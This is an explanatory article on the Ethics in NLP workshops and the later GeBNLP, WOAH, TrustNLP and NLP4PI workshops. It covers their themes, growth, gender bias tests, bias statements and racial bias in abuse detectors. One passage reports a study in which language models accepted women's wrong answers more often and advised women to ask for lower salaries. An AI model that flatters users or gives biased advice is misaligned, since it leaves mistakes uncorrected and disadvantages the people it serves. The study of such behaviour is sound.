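# The workshops that followed the Workshop on Ethics in NLP

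## What did the Ethics in NLP workshop leave for others to take up?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. The Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing (EthNLP) was a one-day meeting about the harm such systems can do and the duties of the people who build them. It took place twice, in Valencia in 2017 and in New Orleans in 2018, and its agenda combined bias, exclusion, privacy and government use of the technology. Four narrower workshops now cover much of the same subject matter: GeBNLP on gender bias, WOAH on online abuse, TrustNLP on trustworthy systems and NLP4PI on NLP for social benefit. They can loosely be called successors because they continue some of EthNLP's themes and involve some of the same people, but there is no sign that anyone formally handed the agenda over.

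The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, runs several large conferences, including its annual meeting, also called ACL, regional meetings for Europe (EACL), the Americas (NAACL) and Asia and the Pacific (AACL), and EMNLP, on empirical methods. A workshop is a meeting of about a day held alongside one of these conferences. A group of researchers proposes a subject, and if the conference accepts it, they write their own call for papers and find their own reviewers. Workshops appeal to researchers because a few people with a common interest can get a room, a day and a volume of proceedings without having to persuade a whole conference that the interest matters. EACL's *Workshops* page lists those accepted for March 2027, including one on hallucinated output where precision matters and the eighth edition of one on African languages.

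Workshops can also grow. EMNLP began as one, with 14 accepted papers. Its thirtieth edition, in 2025, accepted more than 3,000, according to general chair Dirk Hovy's welcome in Underline's *EMNLP 2025 Workshops Program* (2025). Hovy had helped to organise both editions of EthNLP.

### The two meetings

Ethics had very little place in NLP before the workshop. For *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) searched the ACL's online archive for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper mostly about the legal status and quality of data sets. They argued that NLP had long worked on newspaper text and novels, whose authors were too remote for the research to affect them, so nobody thought of it as research on human subjects. Social media changed that because the text now came from living people whom the results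 could affect.

The following year Hovy, an NLP researcher, and Shannon Spruit, who works on the ethics of technology, organised the first EthNLP with four colleagues from universities, Google, Microsoft and a German research institute. It was held on 4 April 2017, alongside EACL. The front matter of *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (Hovy, Spruit and colleagues, 2017) lists 13 papers: four talks, eight posters and a demonstration. The organisers gave each talk a discussant from outside the authors' specialism, and invited a human rights researcher and three speakers from computing. The papers' topics ranged from clinical text to the ethics of shared tasks, in which teams compete to solve the same problem on the same data. Gender was the only social category with its own session.

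The second meeting, on 5 June 2018 alongside NAACL, drew fewer submissions. *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (Alfano, Hovy and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers selected three for talks, and only two of those were published in the workshop's proceedings. The organisers had added a non-archival option, which let authors present work without publishing it there, because the disciplines they hoped to attract have different publishing habits. The number of published papers therefore slightly overstates the decline. The programme also had five invited speakers and an hour of round-table discussion, and the organisers gave out more than $5,000 in scholarships.

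In one of the two archival papers, abstracted in *Proceedings of the Second ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (Alfano, Hovy and colleagues, 2018), Allen Schmaltz proposed that papers on user-facing systems include a summary for lay readers and an "AI Safety Disclosure". In the other, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser sent sexual harassment and bullying to conversational systems such as Amazon's Alexa and recorded the replies. Commercial systems mostly avoided answering, and chatbots with hand-written rules often deflected. Systems that had learned from data sometimes replied in ways a user could take as flirting, or turned aggressive. One of these was the researchers' own, trained on "clean" data, and they concluded that biased data was not the cause. The third talk, by Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad, examined gender and race bias in two hundred systems for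 sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative.

The series seems to have ended with the second workshop, in 2018. The organisers closed that year's preface by welcoming "the continued interest in this important topic" and did not mention a third meeting. No later call for one seems to exist.

### The six themes

The organisers of the Workshop on Ethics in NLP described their subject most fully in the *Second Call for Papers* for the 2018 meeting. They named six themes: bias, exclusion and inclusion, overgeneralization, exposure, dual use, and privacy protection. Four of these (exclusion, overgeneralization, exposure and dual use) come from Hovy and Spruit's 2016 paper, which also contains the reasoning behind them.

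Exclusion starts in the data, because any collection of text carries traces of the people who wrote it. A model trained on that text treats all later language as though the same people had written it, so it works worse for everyone else. Hovy and Spruit cited studies in which the best systems of the time were significantly less accurate on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. One simple remedy is to use less text from the over-represented group. The 2018 call extended the theme to cover the exclusion of beliefs and the question of when to involve the people a system will serve.

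Overgeneralization is a fault in the model, which gives an answer without good grounds for it. If a system that guesses people's ages from their writing congratulates someone on retiring on their 30th birthday, the mistake does little harm. But a developer with the right training data can use the same method to guess religion or sexual orientation, where a wrong guess can do real damage. Hovy and Spruit proposed asking "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" If so, the developer can let the model abstain below some level of confidence, or penalise the dangerous errors more heavily in training.

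Exposure problems come from what researchers choose to study. Underexposure means that some languages get too little attention. In a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, which developers needed to build basic tools. Overexposure is harder to pin down. If paper after paper reported that one group's language was difficult to process, readers might come to think of the group itself as difficult or abnormal. The paper offered no technical fix for either problem and suggested that overexposure might become visible only in hindsight.

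Dual use means that the same language technology can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can help establish who wrote a historical text but can also unmask an anonymous political dissenter. Hovy and Spruit doubted that individual researchers could do much about this and called for a concerted effort by the community. The 2018 organisers also raised the close ties between NLP research, government and industry.

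Privacy is the odder addition of the two remaining themes, because Hovy and Spruit had deliberately left it out. They thought it was important but not specific to NLP, and wanted to "move beyond privacy" to questions of social justice. The workshop's organisers, including Hovy, put it back. Their examples included removing identifying details from biomedical documents. That task depends on language processing, so the original reason for leaving privacy out seems a bit too simple.

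Bias appears throughout the 2016 paper, but as a cause (skewed data) or a consequence (confirmed prejudice) of the other problems. The organisers made it a separate theme in the 2018 call, and gave as examples implicit bias and reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Rachael Tatman's poster at the first workshop, on gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions, is a concrete example. Captions that fail speakers of some dialects are also a case of exclusion, so the six themes overlap. They were prompts for submissions, and some drew far more than others. Three of the 13 titles from 2017 contain the word "gender", and none mentions dual use.

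### The four later workshops

| Workshop | First edition | Editions, counting 2026 | Date and host in 2026 | Archival papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeBNLP (gender bias) | 2019 | 7 | 9 November, AACL, online only | – |
| WOAH (online abuse; at first called ALW) | August 2017 | 10 | 29 October, EMNLP, Budapest | 14 in 2017, 38 in 2025 |
| TrustNLP (trustworthy NLP) | 2021 | 6 | 4 July, ACL, San Diego | 8 in 2021, 41 in 2026 |
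| NLP4PI (positive impact) | 2021 | 5 | October, EMNLP, Budapest | 16 in 2021, 26 in 2025 |

The paper counts cover three of the four series. The count for the abuse workshop starts with the 14 papers in its first volume, *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (Waseem, Chung and colleagues, 2017). Later figures come from the ACL Anthology, the society's archive, on its pages for the *Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* and the *Workshop on NLP for Positive Impact (NLP4PI)*. The Anthology counts each volume's front matter as a paper, so the table lists one fewer paper per volume than the Anthology does.

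TrustNLP offers a way to check the correction. In *From Interpretability to Control*, workshop organisers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted 144 archival papers over six editions, 41 of them in 2026. The Anthology's page for the *Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP)* gives 9, 9, 29, 22 and 39 for the first five. Subtracting one from each of those counts and adding the 41 from 2026 also gives 144.

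The three workshops grew unevenly. WOAH had 24 papers in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and 18 in 2023, so nearly all of its recent growth came in a single year. TrustNLP grew from 8 papers to 28 in 2023, its first edition after the release of ChatGPT. NLP4PI has no volume for 2023. Some of the increase presumably reflects the growth of NLP as a whole, since EMNLP alone had more than 8,000 submissions in 2025. Still, each of the three now publishes at least twice as many papers a year as EthNLP did at its peak.

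There is firm evidence that TrustNLP met in San Diego in 2026, because Gupta and colleagues analysed the papers from that meeting. The evidence is weaker for WOAH and NLP for Positive Impact, which were both due to meet at EMNLP in Budapest. MCML (2026), a Munich research centre, listed the conference for 24 to 29 October, with five workshop papers by its own members. EMNLP did go ahead, since Valentin (2026), in *EMNLP 2026*, reported an award that researchers from Dresden and Leipzig received there. WOAH's third call for papers gave 29 October as its date, and Agostina, writing for the organisers before this tenth edition, was already recruiting people to run the eleventh. NLP for Positive Impact (2026) had circulated a second call for its fifth edition. Both workshops very probably met, but their organisers made these announcements beforehand.

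It is less certain that the seventh edition of GeBNLP took place. Basta (2026), in *Call for Papers*, announced a remote-only workshop for 9 November, at a conference in Hengqin, China. The University of Stuttgart's *Agnieszka Faleńska to co-organize the 7th Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP* (2026) confirms that AACL had accepted it. The acceptance makes it likely that the workshop ran, but neither source is a record of the event.

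### How far "successor" fits

The abuse workshop began too early to be called a successor to EthNLP. It first met in Vancouver in August 2017, four months after EthNLP's first meeting and ten months before its second. Given how long a call for papers and reviewing take, its organisers must already have been planning it when EthNLP met in Valencia. "Sibling" would be more accurate. GeBNLP did come later, starting the year after the last EthNLP. TrustNLP and NLP4PI started three years after the last EthNLP, which is a long gap for a handover.

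Ranked by the people they shared with EthNLP, the workshops fall in nearly the reverse order, with the abuse workshop much the closest. Hovy co-organised both series, which began in the same year. Zeerak Waseem, the first-named editor of the abuse workshop's first volume, had reviewed for EthNLP that spring, and Hovy and Spruit had thanked another of its editors, Joel Tetreault, in 2016. At least three more EthNLP reviewers (Derek Ruths, Nikola Ljubešić and Alexis Palmer) wrote papers for that first volume.

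The other links are weak. Will Radford, an early organiser of GeBNLP, and Chris Brockett, an editor of the first NLP4PI volume in 2021, each reviewed for EthNLP in both years. But the 2017 committee had more than 150 members, including many of the best-known people in NLP, so almost any later workshop in the field would share a name or two with it. None of the eight organisers of the 2026 GeBNLP is on either year's committee list. Neither list includes any of the seven editors of TrustNLP's first volume or any of its 13 organisers in 2026.

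Comparing the workshops by theme gives yet another answer. The abuse workshop, the series with the most EthNLP people in it, took up a subject that EthNLP had barely covered. Online abuse is not among the six themes of the 2018 call, although Cercas Curry and Rieser's talk on harassment would have suited the abuse workshop. GeBNLP took up one part of one theme, which had already had its own session in Valencia, and later asked authors to state whom a bias harms and how. NLP4PI took up the beneficial side of dual use.

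TrustNLP shares no people with EthNLP but covers more of its topics than the other workshops that followed. The call for its 2026 meeting, *The 6th Trustworthy NLP Workshop at ACL 2026*, lists fairness and bias, privacy-preserving training, inclusive language models, accountability and dual use. However, its organisers, Gupta and colleagues, call its scope "deliberately narrow" and contrast it with a venue for "AI ethics broadly construed", a phrase that fairly describes EthNLP.

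## How does the gender bias workshop define and test bias?

GeBNLP focuses on gender, one part of EthNLP's broader theme of bias, and has worked with two quite different ideas of bias. Its first meeting, in Florence in August 2019, included a competition that defined bias as a gap in accuracy between feminine and masculine pronouns. From 2020, the organisers asked every author to explain which system behaviour counts as bias, why it is harmful and to whom. Anyone could compare systems by the competition's score, but the winners brought it almost to its ideal value at the first attempt, and it left out most of what worries people about gender bias.

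### The pronoun competition

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. A program that collects facts about people from an encyclopaedia needs it, because many facts appear in sentences that begin with "he" or "she". If the program links "he" to the right man more reliably than it links "she" to the right woman, it will collect fewer correct facts about women.

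There was reason to suspect such a gap because fewer than a quarter of the gendered pronouns in the test portion of OntoNotes, the most widely used collection of texts for this task, are feminine. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) built an alternative from Wikipedia called GAP, for "gendered ambiguous pronouns". They found nine suitable passages with a masculine pronoun for every one with a feminine pronoun, so they sampled the feminine passages more heavily to make the numbers equal. They then ran four existing systems on the new data and divided each system's score on feminine pronouns by its score on masculine ones. The ratios ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 would mean equal scores.

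The ratio depended heavily on the test data, though, so a system's ratio on one dataset may not carry over to another. The system with the best ratio on GAP (0.92) had the worst on OntoNotes (0.75). The ratio for an older system with hand-written rules rose from 0.82 on GAP to 1.12 on OntoNotes, where the system did better on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones.

The 2019 competition kept the format. In one example, from a Wikipedia article about curling, a player called Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to the town of Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days". A system has to decide whether "she" refers to Fujisawa, Motohashi or neither. The answer is Fujisawa, since she is the one moving back. Both names in a GAP passage belong to people of the same gender, so the pronoun's gender doesn't help a system choose between them.

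*Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns (GAP) Shared Task* (Webster, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2019) describes the contest, which ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Google provided $25,000 in prize money, and 263 teams entered. For the final round the organisers prepared 760 new passages, half with feminine and half with masculine pronouns, and kept only those on which three human raters agreed. They hid these among 11,599 unlabelled passages so that nobody could do the work by hand.

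For each passage a system gave a probability to each of the three answers. The organisers ranked the teams by log loss, which depends only on the probability given to the right answer:

log loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

N is the number of passages, p₁ is the probability that the system gave to the right answer for the first passage, and so on. A perfect system scores 0, and one that always gives each of the three answers a probability of one third scores about 1.10. The winner, Sandeep Attree, scored 0.13667, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities his system gave to the right answers was about 0.87 (e to the power of −0.13667). Confident mistakes lower this mean sharply. A single passage with only 0.01 on the right answer adds about as much to the score as 34 passages with 0.87.

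The organisers also calculated F1, the measure used in the original GAP study, which combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of true links it finds. Attree's system scored 96.2 out of 100, with a feminine-to-masculine score ratio of 0.99. The second- and third-prize winners had the same ratio. Hardly any of the teams had taken specific steps to reduce gender bias.

### What near parity leaves open

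The organisers wanted to test whether fair data sets are enough to solve gender bias, and they thought the results tended to support the idea. The support seems weak. All the teams that described their systems used BERT, a Google language model trained partly on Wikipedia, where fewer than 15% of the biographies are about women. The organisers did not report how the same system performs when trained for the task on unbalanced examples, so the better scores may come from a better model. The comparison with the 2018 ratios is also loose, because the earlier systems were trained on OntoNotes and had to find the names in the text themselves, while the 2019 entrants got the two names in advance and could train on the original GAP data.

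A ratio close to 1 is also easier to reach when a system gets nearly everything right. If the winner's 96.2 is roughly the average of the two scores, a ratio of 0.99 means about 96.7 for masculine pronouns and 95.7 for feminine ones. The feminine score's shortfall from 100 is then about 30% larger than the masculine score's. With only 380 passages of each kind, the difference is a few passages and could well be chance, but the sample is also too small to establish parity. The official ranking pooled the two genders, so a team could have won with a system that did much better on one than the other.

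The bigger omission is stereotypes. Both names are of the same gender, so a system never has to choose between a man and a woman, and a program that assumes every doctor is male could still get a perfect score. Other test sets from the same period, such as WinoBias, do test for stereotypes. One WinoBias sentence has a salesperson, a librarian and a "she", and tests whether a system picks the occupation that fits the stereotype instead of the one that fits the sentence.

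GAP is also limited to English and to "he" and "she". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of such test sets, mentions studies in which models trained on GAP did not transfer well to other data. The organisers did not think they had solved the problem. They had used only one of GAP's four settings and wanted future work on gender-neutral pronouns such as "they" and on languages like Japanese that often leave pronouns out.

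### The bias statement

The workshop's second approach grew out of a criticism of the whole field. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP and compared the reasons given for the work with what was then measured or fixed. It sorted most of the harms into two groups. Allocational harms are unfair distributions of things people want, such as jobs or credit. Representational harms come from how a system portrays a group, for example by stereotyping or demeaning its members or failing to recognise that they exist.

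Papers' reasons for studying bias often did not match their methods. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. A typical author would measure stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a program. The author would justify this by the damage the stereotypes might do in screening job applications, but would not look at any applications. Another 23 papers gave only a vague reason or none. Blodgett and colleagues found that 47 papers, about a third, gave reasons with no moral content, such as a loss of accuracy.

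The word "bias" also covered very different things. Some researchers used "racial bias" for programs that link African American names with unpleasant words, and others for programs that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first kind can harm the people a text is about, and the second the people who write it. The pronoun competition had some of the same vagueness. Its organisers reported a gender gap that nearly disappeared, but did not explain who is harmed when a program misreads "she".

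One of the survey's three recommendations was that authors should state why the behaviour they call bias is harmful, in what ways and to whom. GeBNLP required such a statement for its 2020 edition. *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021), which Blodgett co-wrote with four organisers of the pronoun competition, explains how the rule worked. Each submission went to one reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences, who paid particular attention to the statement, while NLP specialists did most of the other reviewing.

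The guide criticizes the statement that biased word embeddings can "contribute to social injustice", because it doesn't specify the injustice or who experiences it. Its better example explains that coreference systems that treat gender as fixed and binary are harmful because they exclude non-binary and transgender people. The same criticism largely applies to the 2019 competition.

For a system that translates from Turkish, where the pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "they", an author might write something like this:

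The study counts it as bias when the system translates the Turkish pronoun "o", which has no gender, as "he" in sentences about doctors and "she" in sentences about nurses. This is a representational harm to women who are doctors and men who are nurses, because the English describes them wrongly, and to non-binary people, because it leaves them out. Someone could also miss out on a job if an employer reads a translated reference, but the study does not measure that. The definition is based on the judgement that a translator should not add a gender that the writer left open, even if "they" sounds less natural to some readers.

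The statement makes it possible for a reader to disagree with the last sentence. Readers can also challenge the real example in the guide, which comes from a paper by Christine Basta and colleagues on gender and occupations. Basta and her co-authors believed that links between gender and occupation in word embeddings were a symptom of inadequate training. But if people mostly write about male engineers, a good training method will pick that up, and someone still has to decide whether the program should correct for it.

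It is hard to tell how much difference the rule has made. Hardmeier and colleagues report that authors received it well and that several got useful suggestions from the special reviewers, but they give no before-and-after comparison. The 2025 call for papers, on GeBNLP's *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* page, kept the requirement and also encouraged authors to use definitions of harm and discrimination from outside NLP. The first call for the 2026 meeting, which Basta sent out, does not mention the statement, so the organisers may have dropped it or left the details for later.

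### More languages, more kinds of bias

In 2019 the workshop received 19 submissions, not counting competition entries, and accepted 13. The preface to GeBNLP's *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes many of them as studies of word embeddings. In 2025 the workshop received 58 submissions, up from 36 the year before, and accepted 35 as archival papers and four for presentation only, according to GeBNLP's *The 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

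The workshop had also widened to cover more languages and more kinds of bias. GeBNLP (2024) already included work on Turkish, Bangla, Hindi and Norwegian, and the 2025 papers added Maltese, Nepali, Filipino, Farsi, Twi and Amharic, among others. One paper was about non-binary forms in French, and another tested Norwegian models for prejudice about disability, age and nationality as well as gender. The 2026 call for papers lists race, ethnicity, religion and ability among the things that can combine with gender, and encourages authors to go beyond two genders. The wider field has been slower to broaden, and *Queer NLP* (2026), a survey of research on queer people and language technology, found that researchers rarely involve queer people, consider overlapping identities or work on languages other than English.

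The 2025 workshop paper *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues) shows how much the choice of test matters. It reports three experiments on four language models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini. In the first, the researchers told each model that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, and gave it 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects. They then compared the scores in pairs, such as male against female, in each subject. Of 720 comparisons, five were statistically significant, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to 36.

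In the second experiment, the user was presented as a man or a woman. The user gave an answer and asked whether it was right. There were more significant differences than in the first experiment, and in all of them the model accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that training has made models more agreeable towards groups that are often the target of prejudice. A bias statement would be useful here because a higher approval rate can harm women, for example by leaving a student's mistakes uncorrected, even though it looks like an advantage.

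In the third experiment, the user asked a model what salary to request at an upcoming job interview in Denver. The researchers varied the field, the seniority and the user's description, and repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 pairs of descriptions, 111 (27.8%) led to significantly different advice. The researchers do not mention a correction for multiple comparisons here, but chance would account for only about 20 pairs. In many cases the models suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men. Only one pair in ten compares a man with a woman, and the rest are about ethnicity or migration, so the 27.8% is not a measure of gender bias.

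Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the descriptions with the highest average salaries, and did the same with the lowest. The suggested salary was significantly higher for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. A large gap was to be expected, since they had picked the two extremes from the same kind of test, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to gender. All the experiments were in English, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Still, the salary question comes much closer to allocational harm than most of the work that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, and the same models had looked almost unbiased in the quiz. The paper's bias statement summarises the three experiments and calls for debiasing, but doesn't spell out who is harmed and how.

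### Criticism from inside the workshop

Some contributors think the problem is more basic than missing explanations. In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado (2025) draws on queer studies, a humanities field that examines how categories of gender and sexuality arise and whom they exclude. The paper focuses mainly on methods that use word embeddings and challenges two assumptions behind them.

According to the first, bias is something a system has or lacks, so one score can capture it. A well-known test measures whether the words for one group lie closer to pleasant or unpleasant words than the words for another group do. Calado objects that the score combines insults, stereotypes and lack of mention, which have different effects and need different remedies. In one study, names that were rare in the training text also scored as more negative, so a lack of mentions looked like hostility. A link between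 women and motherhood is also not necessarily an insult.

The second assumption is that fairness means symmetry between two genders. One method of removing bias adjusts the embeddings until "babysit" is as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". Calado argues that pairs such as male and female were never symmetrical, and that treating them as if they were hides both the difference in power between them and everyone who fits neither. Calado prefers methods that add to the variety of gender expressions to ones that try to subtract bias from the language.

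The feminine-to-masculine ratio from 2019 has the form that Calado criticises, comparing two genders with one number whose ideal value is 1. The argument is less convincing against the salary experiment, which compared two groups and found a gap in dollars, where it is fairly obvious which group is worse off. Simple measures can be useful when the harm is clear, and a good bias statement would help a reader judge whether it is. In *Power(ful) Associations*, Devinney (2025) makes the related complaint that NLP researchers study stereotypes a great deal but largely ignore the social and linguistic mechanisms that make them work.

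GeBNLP now shares the subject with several other workshops. LT-EDI, which began in 2021, covers a broader range of topics, including race, disability and replies to hate speech. Its *Sixth Workshop on Language Technology for Equality, Diversity and Inclusion* is planned for July 2026 in San Diego. GITT's *4th International Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, planned for June 2026 in Tilburg, deals only with translation and other work across languages. Queer in AI (2025) held its own workshop at NAACL. The workshops overlap. For example, three of GITT's six organisers had published a data set of gender-ambiguous sentences for translation at GeBNLP the year before.

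## How did the workshop on abusive language widen to online harms?

The workshop began as the Workshop on Abusive Language Online (ALW), which focused on detecting insults, bullying and hate speech. Since 2020 it has been called the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH), and it now also covers misinformation, radicalisation and the harm that moderation software can do. That harm makes it hard to treat abuse and bias as separate topics. A study presented at the 2019 meeting suggested that programs meant to protect minorities from abuse were flagging the language of one of those minorities far too often.

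### What the founders wanted

Wendy Chun, a media scholar, founded the workshop with three NLP researchers, Waseem, Tetreault and Hovy. In their first call for papers, *1st ACL Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (Chun, 2017), they argued that NLP was in a unique position to detect and filter abuse automatically but could not deal with the problem alone. They wanted help from law, psychology, sociology, gender studies and critical race theory, among other fields. A program can learn to remove posts like those its developers have labelled abusive, but people need other kinds of expertise to work out which posts do serious damage and what a platform may lawfully take down.

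The programme, printed in ACL's *The First Workshop on Abusive Language Online* (2017), followed this plan. Both invited speakers came from outside academia. Carol Todd had founded an organisation against online exploitation and bullying after her daughter Amanda died by suicide, and Brianna Wu was a video game developer who had received threats against herself and her family. One panel included Sora Han, who teaches law and criminology, and Lucas Dixon of Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. Two Facebook employees were among the reviewers. Each paper had three reviewers from NLP and at least one from outside it. GeBNLP later used a similar arrangement for its bias statements.

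Most of the 14 papers were still about detection, but one described the legal framework in Slovenia, and another studied arguments on Twitter in which strangers sometimes changed each other's attitudes.

### Four kinds of abuse

Another of the 14 papers tried to sort out the field's vocabulary. Researchers had built separate data sets for hate speech, cyberbullying, harassment and offensive language, and their labels conflicted, so some messages that one team called hate speech were merely offensive to another. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, proposed asking two questions instead. Does the abuse target a particular person or a whole group, and is it explicit or implicit? The answers give four combinations, shown here with invented examples:

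| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Against a person | "Sam, you're a complete idiot." | "Brilliant question, Sam. Did you think of it all by yourself?" |
| Against a group | "People from Northfield are all idiots." | "Count your spoons if anyone from Northfield comes to dinner." |

A program that searches for the word "idiot" will find both explicit examples and miss both implicit ones. The remark to Sam consists entirely of friendly words, and the one about spoons makes sense only to a reader who realises that it accuses people of theft. Users of some forums replaced ethnic slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google", which no filter could block without also blocking ordinary conversation. Today's language models would probably detect the accusation in the spoons joke, but no model can determine from the remark to Sam alone whether he really asked a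 brilliant question.

Explicit abuse is easier to find, but a list of bad words is not enough to find it either. "I felt like a complete idiot" is not abuse, and people often use slurs casually among friends or quote slurs that were used against them.

Waseem and colleagues also expected human raters to recognise abuse more easily when it targets a particular person, because there is a victim to consider. They cited 93% agreement between raters in a study of cyberbullying, compared with scores of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for hate speech, harassment and offensive language. These figures are not really comparable, because the latter scores are kappa values, which correct for the agreement that would occur by chance. If two raters each mark a tenth of posts as bullying, they will agree on 82% of posts by chance, and 93% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.61.

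The typology did have some influence. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey published three years later, in 2020, found that most researchers still sorted posts into abusive and not abusive, but it also described a shift towards labels with several dimensions, such as who the target is and how the abuse is expressed.

### The racial bias study

In 2019, two members of the same team, Thomas Davidson and Ingmar Weber, took up a more worrying problem, racial bias in the data that researchers used to train abuse detectors. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examined five datasets of tweets. Waseem and Hovy had made one, Waseem had made another, and teams led by Davidson, Jennifer Golbeck and Antigoni-Maria Founta had made the other three.

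The researchers trained a simple program on each of the five collections to learn which words and short phrases went with which label. They then ran the programs on tweets from an existing collection, whose makers had used census data on users' neighbourhoods to work out which words were typical of which ethnic groups. This gave them 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled African-American English and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white Americans. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and calculated the average share that each program flagged.

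| Training data | Who labelled it | Label | African-American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson's team | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson's team | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck's team | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
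| Founta's team | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta's team | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The study made 11 comparisons, including a few for rarer labels and spam. In nine of them, the program flagged significantly more tweets in African-American English. The only significant difference in the other direction was for racism in the first collection, where the program flagged well under 1% of the tweets in either group. The gaps were largest with Davidson's own data.

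Nobody had checked which of the tweets were really abusive, so a higher rate of flags does not prove error. The two groups might also use certain words at different rates, so Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, first a sexist insult and then a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. Among tweets with the sexist insult, the program trained on the Founta data labelled 7.4% of those in African-American English as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others.

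The overall rates are also suspiciously high. Founta's team had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The program trained on their data put 28.9% of the tweets in African-American English in one of its two abuse categories, about twice the 14.1% for other tweets. Unless the test tweets were very unusual, most of these flags must have been false alarms.

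The researchers suspected that the problem came from how the teams had collected and labelled their data. Most had searched Twitter for words associated with abuse, which brought in many harmless tweets by people who use those words differently. The raters then labelled the tweets without knowing who was speaking to whom. Using expert raters might not solve the problem, because classifiers trained on data labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists still marked tweets in African-American English as sexist twice as often.

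Davidson and colleagues advised against using any of the five collections to take action against real users. Their programs were deliberately basic, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about the software platforms were running at the time. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, later examined the content of the Founta data and found that raters had disproportionately judged certain topics associated with African-American English to be abusive. Prejudice against the dialect also appears in newer language models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten recent models for the adjectives they associate with speakers of different dialects. When the scenario involved a roommate, all ten linked African-American English with more negative adjectives, although the test measured attitudes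 rather than abuse detection.

The study is a good argument for working on bias and abuse together. A team that measured only how much abuse its program caught could have made things worse for African Americans without noticing. If the team worked only on bias, it could remove the gap by flagging nothing, which would leave the same people exposed to racist abuse. The abuse workshop accepted the paper on racial bias in 2019, when it met at the same conference as the first GeBNLP.

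### The new name

The workshop changed its name between that meeting and the following spring. The 2019 call still used the old name, although ALW had by then put legal, social and policy questions at the top of its list of topics. The new name had appeared by May 2020 in a call on LINGUIST List.

The organisers don't seem to have published a reason for the change, but their theme for 2020, "Social Bias and Unfairness in Online Abuse Detection", suggests one. In their call, ACL's *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2020), they warned that biased detectors could worsen the injustices they were supposed to reduce. Unlike "abusive language", which describes only what users write, "harms" can also include a platform wrongly removing users' posts.

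The organisers also opened the workshop to reports from charities and campaign groups. It received 53 submissions, 42 from academics and three from civil society, according to the preface to the proceedings, *The Fourth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms* (2020). Three of the accepted papers included a social science perspective, which the organisers described as a significant improvement on the previous two years. That so few papers counted as an improvement suggests the workshop had made little progress towards the meeting of disciplines its founders hoped for.

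The workshop's scope was much wider by 2025 than in 2017. The 2017 call had named bullying, scapegoating and hate speech, all things people say to or about each other. The organisers' theme for 2025 was "Harms Beyond Hate Speech", and in ACL's *The 9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH)* (2025) they listed child sexual abuse material, radicalisation, misinformation and the incitement of genocide. The 2026 call added privacy violations, the effects of recommendation systems and harms that AI causes.

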